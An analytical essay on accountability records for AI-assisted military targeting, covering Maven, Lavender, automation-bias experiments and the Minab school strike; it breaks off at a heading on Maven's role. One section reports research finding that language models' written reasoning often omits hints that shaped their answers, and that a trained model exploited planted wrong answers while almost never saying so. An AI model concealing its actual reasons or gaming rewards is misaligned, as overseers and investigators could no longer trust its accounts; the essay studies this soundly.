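The strongest argument for secrecy is that disclosure can get people killed. The Taliban, for example, would have had an obvious reason to look for the Kunduz informant. Video can reveal a sensor's capabilities, and a casualty worksheet can reveal a weapon's effects. Allies may also stop sharing intelligence if a foreign judge can publish it, which would leave their partners with less information for checking targets.

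The main argument against deferring to government secrecy claims is that the government often decides what to classify in a case where it is also the defendant. In *Reynolds*, a claim of secrecy protected an accident report that mostly recorded poor maintenance. Officials can also publicly describe a strike as precise and lawful while withholding the records needed to test that description.

Both arguments are better applied to particular facts than to a whole file. A patrol's position may be harmless to reveal a week later, while an informant's name may stay dangerous for decades. A court can often learn when a report arrived, what it claimed and how analysts had rated its source without learning who the source was. A judge who reads the original can check that the summary is fair, a safeguard that was missing in *Reynolds*.

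The Generalbundesanwalt's published decision on Kunduz shows how much a government can release about a strike, and how redactions can make that material harder to evaluate. The decision includes a detailed timeline, the discussion of weapons and the number of calls to the informant. It also says that the captain had rated the informant "usually reliable", his highest rating for any Afghan source up to then, but the prosecutors cut the passages that explain this assessment. Readers learn that Klein asked seven times whether civilians were present, but without those passages they cannot properly judge whether he had good reason to believe the answer.

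## What does an AI targeting system record about its recommendations?

Prosecutors in the Kunduz case could ask a captain why he trusted his informant, but when software points out a target, investigators depend on what the system saved. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) explains that decision-support systems can flag information, forecast events or recommend actions. Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon, flags possible targets and recommends ways to attack them. American forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran.

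### From a camera to a strike order

Maven Smart System came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes a map-based screen that combines drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024 and has added more since.

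Computer-vision models search the images for objects such as vehicles or rocket launchers, and a yellow box appears on the user's screen around each possible target. Detectors of this kind normally give each object a label and a score between 0 and 1, and the software displays only objects that score above a set threshold. Maven's scores and thresholds are not public.

The detector's confidence threshold affects how strongly a box indicates a real target. In a hypothetical example, an area contains 1,000 vehicles, ten of which are rocket launchers. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector marks nine launchers and 5 per cent of the other vehicles, or about 50, so about 15 per cent of the 59 or so boxes are correct. At a threshold of 0.9, it marks six launchers and about five other vehicles. More than half the boxes are now correct, but the detector misses four launchers. An investigator therefore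 needs the threshold and the error rates, as well as a picture of the box, to judge how much reason the box gave anyone to suspect the vehicle.

Raw video may not show what the operator saw either. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Katrina Manson, a reporter who wrote a book about Project Maven, told Hendrix about early trials in Somalia. The algorithms assessed each frame separately, so their markings on the video flickered on and off. The team also had to choose between marking people with an outline or a solid blob, and a blob could hide a weapon on a person's shoulder. An investigator would need a recording that includes the markings as they appeared at the time.

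Users can accept or reject the labels and turn a detection into a target. An algorithm then ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could attack it, and the user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the software passes a request up the chain of command for approval and can store the damage assessment afterwards. Large language models can also search thousands of detections for patterns and suggest what to do next. Maven used Anthropic's Claude for this until at least early 2026.

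Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, wrote in a March 2026 post that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026). But the person who decides may see only what earlier steps selected, so an investigator also needs a record of those steps.

### What the software can save

Palantir has published *Create Target*, which tells programmers how to add a target to its target-management software, and *Target Workbench* (2023), a sales brochure for the same product. CSIS reports that Palantir's platform also powers Maven, but neither Palantir document describes how the Pentagon has set Maven up.

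| Step | Trace that the system could save | What the public knows |
|---|---|---|
| Data feeds | Original images and signals, with their sources and times | The number of sources in 2024, but not how long Maven keeps the data |
| Detection | Image, label, score, model version and the box on the screen | Palantir's software has optional fields for the algorithm, its version and the time |
| Threshold | The setting, any changes to it, and objects that scored just below it | Nothing about Maven's settings |
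| Ranking | The whole list, the factors behind it and the options the user rejected | Some of the factors; the brochure promises to capture users' decisions |
| User's action | Who acted, when, and what was on the screen | The brochure promises a list of changes to each target and a way to require approvals |

*Create Target* requires a target record to have a name, a board, a stage in the process and security settings. A written description and a field called "detectionReasoning" are optional. In the published example, that field identifies the target as an automatic AI detection and gives the algorithm's name and version, the time, the language model and its instructions. It also contains debugging logs and a one-sentence explanation that attributes the detection to "unusual heat signatures".

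An investigator would find most of this useful, but the example does not include a score, a threshold or a link to the image. An example in an earlier version, Palantir's *Create a Target*, also linked to the configuration, which might have recorded the threshold. The documentation shows that the software has a field for the origin of a detection, but not that any armed force fills it in.

Palantir's *Audit logs* describes a separate record, the general activity logs for Foundry, the company's general data platform. These logs record who did what, when, and which files or systems were involved, but not why. They usually don't assign actions by software accounts to any customer organisation, so those actions are normally missing when an organisation exports its own records. If a detector runs under such an account, the export might show an analyst opening a target but not the automatic step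 that created it.

Customers can also set the exported copy to delete entries after a chosen period of up to 730 days. The Iraqis suing over Hawija brought their case more than six years after the strike. The Pentagon may keep its own logs for longer, but the default product does not guarantee that they will still exist when a court asks for them.

According to the brochure, which makes broader claims than the technical pages, the software will show users nearby entries on the no-strike list and warn them when intelligence is getting old. If the software saved those warnings, they could be important evidence of what a user knew. But the brochure is marketing material and disclaims any warranty, so it is weak evidence of what a particular system saved on a given night.

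American intelligence products can also carry a label showing that a machine made them. In 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, announced that the agency was marking such products "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). According to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, the label includes a grid showing whether a machine analysed the image or only distributed the product. Software fills in the label. The agency would not release the template.

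A label like this could prove that a commander knew no person had checked an image. It is less clear whether the label carries over when an analyst copies the location from a labelled product into a target folder. If it does not, someone who reads only the folder will not know that a machine found the target.

### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On the night of 2 to 3 February 2024, American aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in response to a drone attack that had killed three US service members in Jordan. In al-Qaim, an Iraqi town near the Syrian border, a strike hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student who was standing a few metres away, according to his brother. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports the findings of a joint investigation with *The Independent*.

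Later that month Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, said that machine learning had helped narrow down the targets for that night's strikes. In Bloomberg News' *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes*, Moore added that the military used Maven to find possible targets but not to verify them, and that a person checked the result of every step involving AI. In exercises in late 2023, software that proposed weapons or an order of attack had often done worse than people. Moore's account suggests that an algorithm may have drawn attention to a target, but not that it approved the strike.

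The military was slow to acknowledge the death. In a report at the end of 2024, it accepted that two civilians had probably died in the night's strikes but did not say whether they were in Iraq or Syria, according to Airwars' record of the strike. In January 2025 an Air Force general signed a two-line condolence letter to al-Rawi's family that did not explain what had happened. A Pentagon report that July confirmed the death of one man.

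When the journalists asked whether AI had contributed to the error, a Central Command spokesperson said a comprehensive internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson also said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 Moore had described. The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026) adds that the command had found no errors in the analysts' vetting or the collateral damage estimate.

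These replies are hard to reconcile. If the command cannot match the strike to Moore's list, it needs another record of how analysts found the target to rule out AI. "No indication" may mean only that the file did not mention AI, as one would expect if nobody was required to record its use or asked about it. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American civilian casualty assessments, including the collection released to the *New York Times*, and found that they did not cover the technology used to select targets.

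Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, told *The Independent* that the reply implied the military was not keeping records of its targeting assessments and could not trace the intelligence behind a strike. She may be right, but a spokesperson's reply doesn't prove it, because the log could be with another unit or agency, or nobody may have searched for it. The Dutch defence ministry was equally definite about the Hawija video, which was in its archives all along. Still, two years after the strike, the responsible command could not give a consistent answer to a basic question about how it chose the target. Dorsey argues in The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) that a state is responsible for knowing whether it used AI in any of its strikes.

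The answer alone would not explain al-Rawi's death. If the car was a lawful target and he was a bystander, an investigator should look first at the collateral damage estimate and at what anyone could see of the street. If the car was the wrong target, the investigator would need to know whether an algorithm had labelled it and what the analysts checked afterwards. US officials told Bloomberg that Maven's accuracy could fall below 30 per cent in some conditions, and Airwars gives desert terrain like that of western Iraq as an example. The public statements do not identify the strike's intended target.

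### A saved output is not a saved reason

Suppose the investigators did find a complete entry for the car, with the model's version, the time and a score of 0.93. They would know that the system had flagged the car, but not why. A modern detector computes a score from the image's pixels through millions of calculations, using numbers set during training. None of those numbers stands for a reason such as "there are launch rails on the roof". If an analyst had written that phrase in a target folder, an investigator could check the image for the rails.

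Scores for people are harder to check. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) describes Skynet, a program that the US National Security Agency reportedly used to analyse mobile-phone records from Pakistan. It gave people high scores if their travel and contacts resembled those of couriers for terrorist groups. In 2015, The Intercept published leaked slides that gave Ahmad Zaidan, a journalist, as an example of a high-scoring result. Zaidan, who later sued over the American target list, travelled to interview militants, so his phone records could look like a courier's, and the score alone could not distinguish him from one.

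An investigator could try running the model again. If the military has kept the exact model, settings and input, a vision model should give the same score or one very close to it. But Maven changes often. Probasco found that its developers worked in 90-day cycles with at least 21 companies, and that the contractor in charge regularly replaced suppliers. When soldiers noticed that changes in the weather were making an algorithm less accurate, the developers modified it. Testing a newer version can't establish what the earlier one flagged at the time of the strike.

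Language models add another difficulty because their output is usually partly random, so the same question can produce different answers. The military may also lose access to a model, and if it has not preserved a copy, nobody can repeat a recommendation that depended on that model. In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over limits on the use of Claude. According to CSIS, the designation requires the Pentagon's suppliers to remove Claude from products they use in Pentagon work. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

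Even if the military keeps the model, the data around it may have changed since the strike. Maven's screen updates live, so a search today would include reports that arrived afterward. Investigators would need to reconstruct what the system contained at the time of the strike.

### Can a generated explanation fill the gap?

Software can produce an explanation together with its output. For images, this is often a coloured map of the areas that supposedly affected the score most. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested such maps by replacing a trained model's internal numbers with random ones. This destroyed what the model had learned, so a faithful map should have changed a lot. The maps from some methods hardly changed, so a convincing map can reflect the outline of an object more than the model's use of it.

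A language model can write its explanation in ordinary sentences, which are easier to read but not necessarily more accurate. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the approximate total while another computed the last digit. When the model was asked how it had reached the correct answer, 95, it described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the one, instead of the calculation it had used.

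In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, measured how often this kind of mismatch occurs. They gave multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint, to two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The hint might be a remark that a professor preferred a certain answer, or an answer hidden in the accompanying data. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint.

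| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentioned the hint, average over all types | 25 per cent | 39 per cent |
| Average for hints involving improper access or a flaw in the grading | 20 per cent | 29 per cent |

The rates were lower on harder questions. Claude's unfaithful explanations were over 40 per cent longer on average than its faithful ones, so detail was not a sign of completeness. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model in six settings where it could earn points by choosing a planted wrong answer. The model learned to do this in more than 99 per cent of cases, but in five of the six settings its reasoning mentioned the trick less than 2 per cent of the time.

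A targeting system could fail in the same way. Suppose an outdated database entry leads a language model to call a building a barracks, but the model's written explanation cites only vehicles in a satellite image. An investigator who relied on that explanation would check the vehicles and might never look at the database entry. The saved explanation would still be good evidence of what a user read before approving the target, but much weaker evidence of why the system recommended it.

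The percentages do not apply directly to a system like Maven, because the researchers used exam questions and short hints, and both models are now several generations old. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) gives a reason for more confidence in written reasoning. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that when hints were too complicated for a model to use without working through them in writing, the reasoning almost always showed that the model had used them. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence of how a model did a long calculation, such as comparing routes and fuel, than of how it made a quick judgment that a shape is a launcher.

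### Are people's records any better?

People also leave out their real reasons. The analysts in the Kabul case may not have known how much their expectations affected what they saw, and investigators can't retest them fairly because they now know how the strike ended. With a preserved model, investigators can remove an object from an image and see whether the score falls. They can also run the model on thousands of other images to measure how often it mistakes ordinary cars for military ones, which gives a more precise error rate than any interview with an analyst could.

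Software can also record routine facts more consistently. At Chora, the Dutch state could not give the source or time of the report it relied on. A system that automatically saved every incoming report might have supplied both. In the Baghuz case, a log of which video each person had open could have helped explain why the ground commander repeatedly received confirmation that there were no civilians. People told Manson that systems like Maven could improve accountability because they tag every piece of data and let headquarters follow what operators do. Manson thought this was possible, but attributed it more to combining data than to AI.

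Automatic records also become more important as the pace of targeting increases. Probasco reported in 2024 that Army leaders wanted units to be able to make 1,000 decisions an hour to choose or dismiss targets. By 2026 Airwars had reported, citing Whitworth, that Maven could already do this. At that speed, a small staff could not write a useful justification for each target by hand.

This is a strong argument for building good logs into targeting software, but it assumes that the military turns logging on and preserves the model and its data. A larger archive is also of little use if assessors do not search it. In al-Rawi's case, Central Command could not say whether AI had been involved, although within weeks of the strike its technology chief had described the use of AI that night.

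Investigators may not be able to get the missing records from the companies that make the tools. Manson told Hendrix that no company has full access to information about how the military uses its tools on classified networks. Palantir or Anthropic might be able to explain how a model worked, but an investigator would still need the military's records to find out what the model produced before a particular strike.

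## Does a logged human approval show that a person decided?

Even a complete record of a model's output would not show how the person who approved the target used it. Suppose an entry shows that user 88 approved target 417 at 02:14:07. If nobody shared the login, the entry identifies the approver. But it would look the same whether that person studied the intelligence for an hour or approved a whole page of targets at once.

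Paper approvals have the same weakness, since a general can sign a list without reading the folders behind it. But a person wrote those folders, so the file contains some human reasoning. When software produces the recommendation, the approval click may be the only human contribution on record.

### Lavender and Gospel

The best-known dispute about such approvals concerns Israel's war in Gaza after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. They described two main systems, Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) for marking buildings and Lavender for marking people.

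According to these officers, Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, by comparing them with known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Officers set the rating above which a person became a possible target, and at its peak the system marked 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender had classified 90 per cent of them correctly. After that, the officers said, their superiors expected them to treat its output much like an order and did not require them to look at the underlying intelligence.

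One senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said the remaining check was whether the target was a man, because the two groups' armed wings have no women. B. often checked this by listening for a male voice, and spent 20 seconds on each of dozens of targets a day. "I had zero added value as a human ..." B. said.

The 20 seconds covered only one stage of the process. B. added that permission to bomb also depended on an examination of collateral damage. Other officers described that examination as crude, with a fixed allowance of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. Even a careful estimate of collateral damage might not have caught a mistaken identity.

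Checking that a target was male could not catch the most common error B. described, in which a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man. If 10 per cent of the 37,000 people on the list were wrongly marked, the check would have removed only the women among those 3,700. The army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list, so this is not an estimate of wrongful deaths. The error rate would also have changed with the threshold, which B. said officers lowered on days when they ran short of targets. B. also said that a broader definition of a Hamas operative brought in police officers and civil defence workers.

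The Israeli military rejects this account. Its statement, published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denied using AI to predict whether a person is a terrorist. It added that "analysts must conduct independent examinations" of each target. A longer explanation by the Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024), updated in October 2026, says that an analyst examines a suggestion and the sources behind it, an authorised intelligence officer approves the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. It also says that neither system may be the sole basis for identifying a target.

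The two accounts are partly compatible, because the military describes its rules while the officers describe what they did. Analysts under pressure can skip an independent examination that the rules require. But the officers also said that their superiors had dropped the requirement for junior militants, which contradicts the military's account.

The military's denial that it scored people is hard to accept. Abraham quotes the head of an Israeli military data science centre, who said in a 2023 lecture that his team ranked the results and determined the threshold. Three people familiar with the systems also told the Washington Post that Lavender gave each person a score, according to The Jerusalem Post.

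There is less evidence about review time. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide are "likely incorrect". It cites the Washington Post's investigation and attributes how the military used Lavender to the confidence levels that commanders accepted. An intelligence official quoted by the NZ Herald said that an officer must sign off on every recommendation. However, an officer can sign off in 20 seconds. B.'s statement is first-hand evidence of how one officer worked, but it does not show how everyone else worked or how long the practice lasted.

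### Records that could settle the dispute

The military could test the officers' account against its own files, provided that it kept them.

| Record | Would support the officers | Would support the military |
|---|---|---|
| Orders in force in late 2023 | Permission to accept Lavender's list after checking the target's sex | A duty to examine every target, with no exception for junior militants |
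| Session logs | Approvals within seconds, with no intelligence opened | Analysts opening calls, images and reports before deciding |
| Analysts' notes | None, or the same text for many people | Reasons specific to each person |
| Rejections | Almost none apart from women | Regular rejections for mistaken identity |
| Threshold history | A lower threshold on days with few targets | Changes with a stated intelligence reason |

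None of these records is public. The military's explanation describes procedures but gives no review times or rejection rates. It first appeared in June 2024, so it is weak evidence of the orders officers followed in the first weeks of the war. The British defence institute RUSI concluded in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that nobody can fully judge the claims unless the military opens its systems. IEMed (2025), a Mediterranean research institute, found that the military still had not done so. Human Rights Watch, in *Gaza: Israeli Military's Digital Tools Risk Civilian Harm*, could not establish when or where the military had used the systems.

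A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, argues that the exact number of seconds matters less than the missing documentation. It concludes that the procedures were inadequate for the pace if the officers are right, and adequate but "undocumented in a way that cannot withstand independent review" if the military is right. The second conclusion goes too far, since the military may be keeping good records secret, though outsiders cannot count records they have not seen in its favour.

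The commander's approval may be even less informative than the analyst's. A former senior Israeli officer said that intelligence reports often did not make clear to commanders whether information came from people or AI, according to Ynetnews. Another former official doubted that the people writing the reports always knew. A commander who received such a report could have considered the target carefully without knowing that nobody had checked the AI output.

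### What review times can show

The pace of targeting limits how long reviewers can spend on each target. If 20 reviewers work for 12 hours on 1,000 targets, they have 240 hours in total, or an average of 14.4 minutes per target.

A team of 20 is realistic. Kahn and colleagues report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven and 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. With 2,000 people, the same calculation would give 24 hours of work per target, though many of them would have had other duties.

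Breaks and briefings would reduce the 14.4 minutes. If each target needed two reviewers, each reviewer would have 7.2 minutes to check it. A commander who had to approve all 1,000 targets in the same 12 hours would have 43 seconds for each.

An average can also hide large differences. The reviewers could spend one minute on each of 900 targets and 135 minutes on each of the other 100, and the average would still be 14.4 minutes. An investigator therefore needs the time spent on the particular target.

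The published totals for Gaza do not prove that reviews were hurried. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported that more than 22,000 targets had been struck by mid-December 2023, or about 320 a day. According to RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI*, the military's targeting directorate had hundreds of soldiers and analysts. If 100 of them had reviewed targets for 12 hours a day, they could have spent almost four person-hours on each target. The directorate had also built a bank of targets before the war. The military has not published how many people checked targets or how it divided the work, so the actual time per target could be far lower.

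Logs of individual sessions are better evidence. The time between opening a file and approving the target is the longest the reviewer can have spent on it in that session. Nobody can read a ten-page file and listen to several intercepted calls in 20 seconds. But the reviewer may have studied the same target the day before or discussed it in a meeting, so an investigator must look for earlier sessions and for notes in other systems. If there are none, a very short time is strong evidence that no real review took place. A long time is much weaker evidence of a careful review, because the reviewer may have left the file open while doing something else.

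Rejection rates can show that a reviewer is missing errors. If a system is wrong about 10 per cent of people, 1,000 recommendations should include about 100 errors. A reviewer who approves all 1,000 is not catching them, whether each approval takes 20 seconds or 20 minutes. A high rejection rate does not prove good judgment, because the reviewer may be rejecting the wrong recommendations. Checking this requires testing reviewers on cases with known answers.

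### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject that advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgment.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's, using features such as the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively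 tested or still in testing.

Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, people with a little knowledge and experience of AI relied on it most. They changed their answer in an estimated 25 per cent of rounds, compared with 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience and 16 per cent for those with the most.

These figures measure how often advice changed people's minds, and some of those changes were for the better. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, hardly more than the 2.5 expected from guessing. Following a well-tested adviser would have been sensible for many of them.

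Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study.

| | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds correct | 77 per cent | 52 per cent |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, share of trials | 3.9 per cent | 9.0 per cent |
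| Estimated rate when the AI advice was wrong | 8.3 per cent | 18.2 per cent |
| Did not switch despite correct AI advice, share of trials | 44.4 per cent | 45.1 per cent |

The second and fourth rows cover the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the advice. The third row comes from a statistical model limited to rounds with wrong advice, so it is a better guide to how often people would accept a bad recommendation.

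The last row probably overstates algorithm aversion. The researchers say they compared only trials in which the advice contradicted a participant's first answer. But they counted 516 trials, which is close to the total number of easier trials with AI advice. That total would be about 524, since 236 cadets had five easier rounds each and four of the nine conditions used AI advice. The figure therefore seems to include cadets who already agreed with the correct advice and had no reason to switch.

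The experiment supports the case for AI decision support, because it suggests that trained people can resist bad advice. Cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public sample changed theirs at nearly the same rate for both. The researchers think training may explain the difference but cannot prove it. The two surveys were also three years apart, and people had gained experience with AI in between.

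Conditions in a targeting cell are harder than in the study. The cadets gave their own answer before they saw any advice, whereas Lavender's users, by their own account, started with a person the system had already marked. The cadets could earn bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of their course marks, while B. described superiors shouting for more targets. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review that found people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. That fits B.'s explanation that officers checked more at first and stopped once Lavender seemed to be right most of the time.

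### The airliner on the tapes

A person can also make a mistake by not using accurate data from a machine. On 3 July 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an Iranian F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's inquiry, had tapes from the ship's Aegis combat system. They showed the airliner climbing steadily from take-off and passing through about 12,000 feet when the ship fired. Crew members had reported it descending towards them, and some still remembered it that way when investigators interviewed them. Fogarty concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew members to distort the data unconsciously.

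The investigator could separate an error by the crew from an error by the machine because he compared the tapes with the testimony. If he had only had testimony, he might have concluded that the aircraft really had descended. A record of only the captain's order to fire would have told him who approved the attack, but not that the captain had acted on a false report.

Aegis recorded the airliner's altitude and a civilian transponder code, but people had to work out from them what the aircraft was. Kahn and colleagues therefore oversimplify when they say that the system correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output. The consoles gave the altitude as a number without showing whether it was rising or falling, so an operator had to compare successive readings during a battle. The tapes could not show who had looked at which reading, but they did show that the correct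 information was on board. That raises the question of whether the designers had made it too hard to use.

### Where responsibility falls

Supporters of AI decision-support tools argue that a named approval keeps responsibility with a person. The Israeli military says that the tools assist analysts and that a commander always makes the decision. David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, told The National (2024) that if things are going wrong in Gaza, "it's because human beings have the wrong rules", not because machines are malfunctioning. Kahn and colleagues similarly treat most over-reliance as human error, unless procedures tell operators to follow the software without thinking.

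With a named approval, an investigator at least knows whom to question first, and people who know their approval is traceable may check more carefully. The Nuremberg ruling on Wilhelm List also makes it hard for a commander to use an inadequate report from a machine as a defense.

Jessica Dorsey makes the opposing case in *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), drawing on joint work with Marta Bo. Dorsey argues that people who regard these systems as mere tools underestimate them. They discount the systems' errors because they assume human oversight will correct them, but the software may already have changed how the human thinks. Dorsey accepts that such systems can also help protect civilians.

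If that is right, a log can lead investigators to blame someone who had no real chance to judge. The article on The Cove describes a commander with 90 seconds to authorise a strike recommended by an ally's model. Analysts the commander has never met have spent 16 hours building the case, and the legal adviser has 30 seconds to respond. The commander's name goes on the approval, although other people made most of the choices that led to it.

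Abraham's sources described several such choices. Someone who had worked with Lavender's data scientists said the team had trained it partly on data about civil defence workers, which made it more likely to mark civilians. Someone authorised its widespread use after the sample check, and someone lowered the threshold when targets ran short. One officer, on his own initiative, added about 1,200 people to a system that tracked when targets were at home, because the number of attacks had fallen. An ordinary approval entry would name B. but none of these people.

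Omand's argument supports recording those choices too. If the rules are wrong, an investigator needs to know who wrote them. Horowitz and Kahn give an older example. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. The organisation's habit of relying on automatic settings also contributed, and a log of the operators' actions alone would not explain how that habit developed.

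The duty to verify targets under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I binds those who plan an attack as well as the last person to approve it, so it can cover the people who set the threshold and the pace. Troops under fire may have only seconds to check a target, but a force that waits for a man to come home before bombing his house has usually chosen when to strike. It can't easily argue that wanting more targets that day made a proper check impossible.

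This does not clear the person who clicked to approve the target. Bo's argument about Minab, that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of recklessness, could apply to an officer who knew that one in ten people marked as targets was marked wrongly and checked only for a male voice. It would apply more strongly to superiors who saw the same sample results and dropped the other checks. If the military is right that analysts had the time, the sources and the authority to refuse, more of the responsibility rests with the analyst who approved a bad target. An investigator could start by finding out whether that analyst had ever rejected a recommendation, and how superiors had reacted.

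## What have the records shown about the Minab school strike?

The Pentagon has not published the targeting records for the school in Minab, so outsiders cannot check who accepted it as a target or what that person had read. Most of what the public knows about these records comes from unnamed officials. In September 2026, people directly involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation described it to Bloomberg News but said they could share only part of what they knew. The Los Angeles Times carried Bloomberg's account as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. Two months earlier, Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*, had cited three unnamed sources. Some of the same people may have spoken to both news organisations, so a claim reported by both may not have two independent sources.

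The evidence from the site is firmer. Amnesty International (2026) used video, satellite images and interviews with three independent sources to establish that an air strike hit the school on the morning of 28 February, and judged that the weapon was probably a Tomahawk. According to the Los Angeles Times, two Tomahawks struck the building and its grounds, and some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible. The newspaper reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. According to Cohen, Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* notes that there is still no final count.

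### The database entry and the 2019 note

The earliest known error was in the intelligence files. People briefed on the preliminary inquiry told the *New York Times* that US Central Command had created the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), according to ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026). The school and the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base had once formed a single compound. ARY News dates the dividing wall and the school's separate entrance to 2016. Commercial satellite images suggest builders had finished the work by 2017, and one from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, the Los Angeles Times reports. Officials told Bloomberg that the site was still classified as a Guard facility when planners proposed it as a target.

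The entry's version history would show what analysts believed about the building and when anyone last examined it. It would also show whether the school had its own facility number or merely lay inside the outline of the base. A separate number would mean that an analyst had identified the school itself as military. Without one, perhaps nobody had considered the building.

Either finding would support Rona's assumption that the planners made an honest mistake, but would not show that the mistake was reasonable. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's instruction allows up to five years between routine checks of target graphics. If the base already had such graphics in 2017, at least one check was due before the strike, when the wall and the playground were visible from above.

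One analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, according to a June Bloomberg report cited by the Los Angeles Times. The analyst logged remarks about them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, which informs targeting.

This note would be good evidence against the state, because it shows that part of the US government had relevant information more than six years before the strike. It would be weak evidence against any individual planner, who may not have had access to the other system. In Kunduz, too, a headquarters had the no-strike list but the gunship's crew did not.

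An investigator would also need the exact wording of the note. Bloomberg's June report described the remarks only as concerning modifications, and "new wall and gate" would be a much weaker warning than "now a primary school". The investigator would also need to know whether the analyst sent a correction to the office that maintained the database entry. If that office received one and did nothing, its staff would have to explain why.

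### Warnings about old data

According to Cohen, important military databases contained warnings that the information on possible Iranian targets was badly outdated. Senior commanders disregarded these warnings and approved strikes, including the one on the school. Two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency" in the rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and that it directly contributed to the mistake.

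If the logs confirm this, they could be the most damaging evidence in the case, because someone who overrides a logged warning cannot later claim that nobody raised the problem. But a warning about old data is less specific than a message identifying a school, since it indicates that the entry may be wrong without identifying the error.

The number of warnings matters too. A commander preparing to hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours may have overridden many warnings with a single order. Suppose that 300 targets had such warnings, and that one in 100 old entries described a place that had since become civilian. A commander who overrode all 300 warnings should have expected about three civilian sites on the list, without knowing which ones. Overriding the warnings anyway would be strong evidence of a failure to take precautions, and would give some support to Bo's argument that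 the planners had at least accepted the risk.

Officials told Bloomberg that the administration's demand for an overwhelming assault had shortened the time for finalising targets, which the commanders could cite in their defence. But the United States chose when to begin the war. Comparing each of 1,000 target entries with a recent image, at ten minutes per entry, would have taken one analyst about 167 hours, or a team of 20 a little over eight hours. Some sites would have needed longer, but at Minab the wall and the playground had been visible for years.

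### What part did Maven play?

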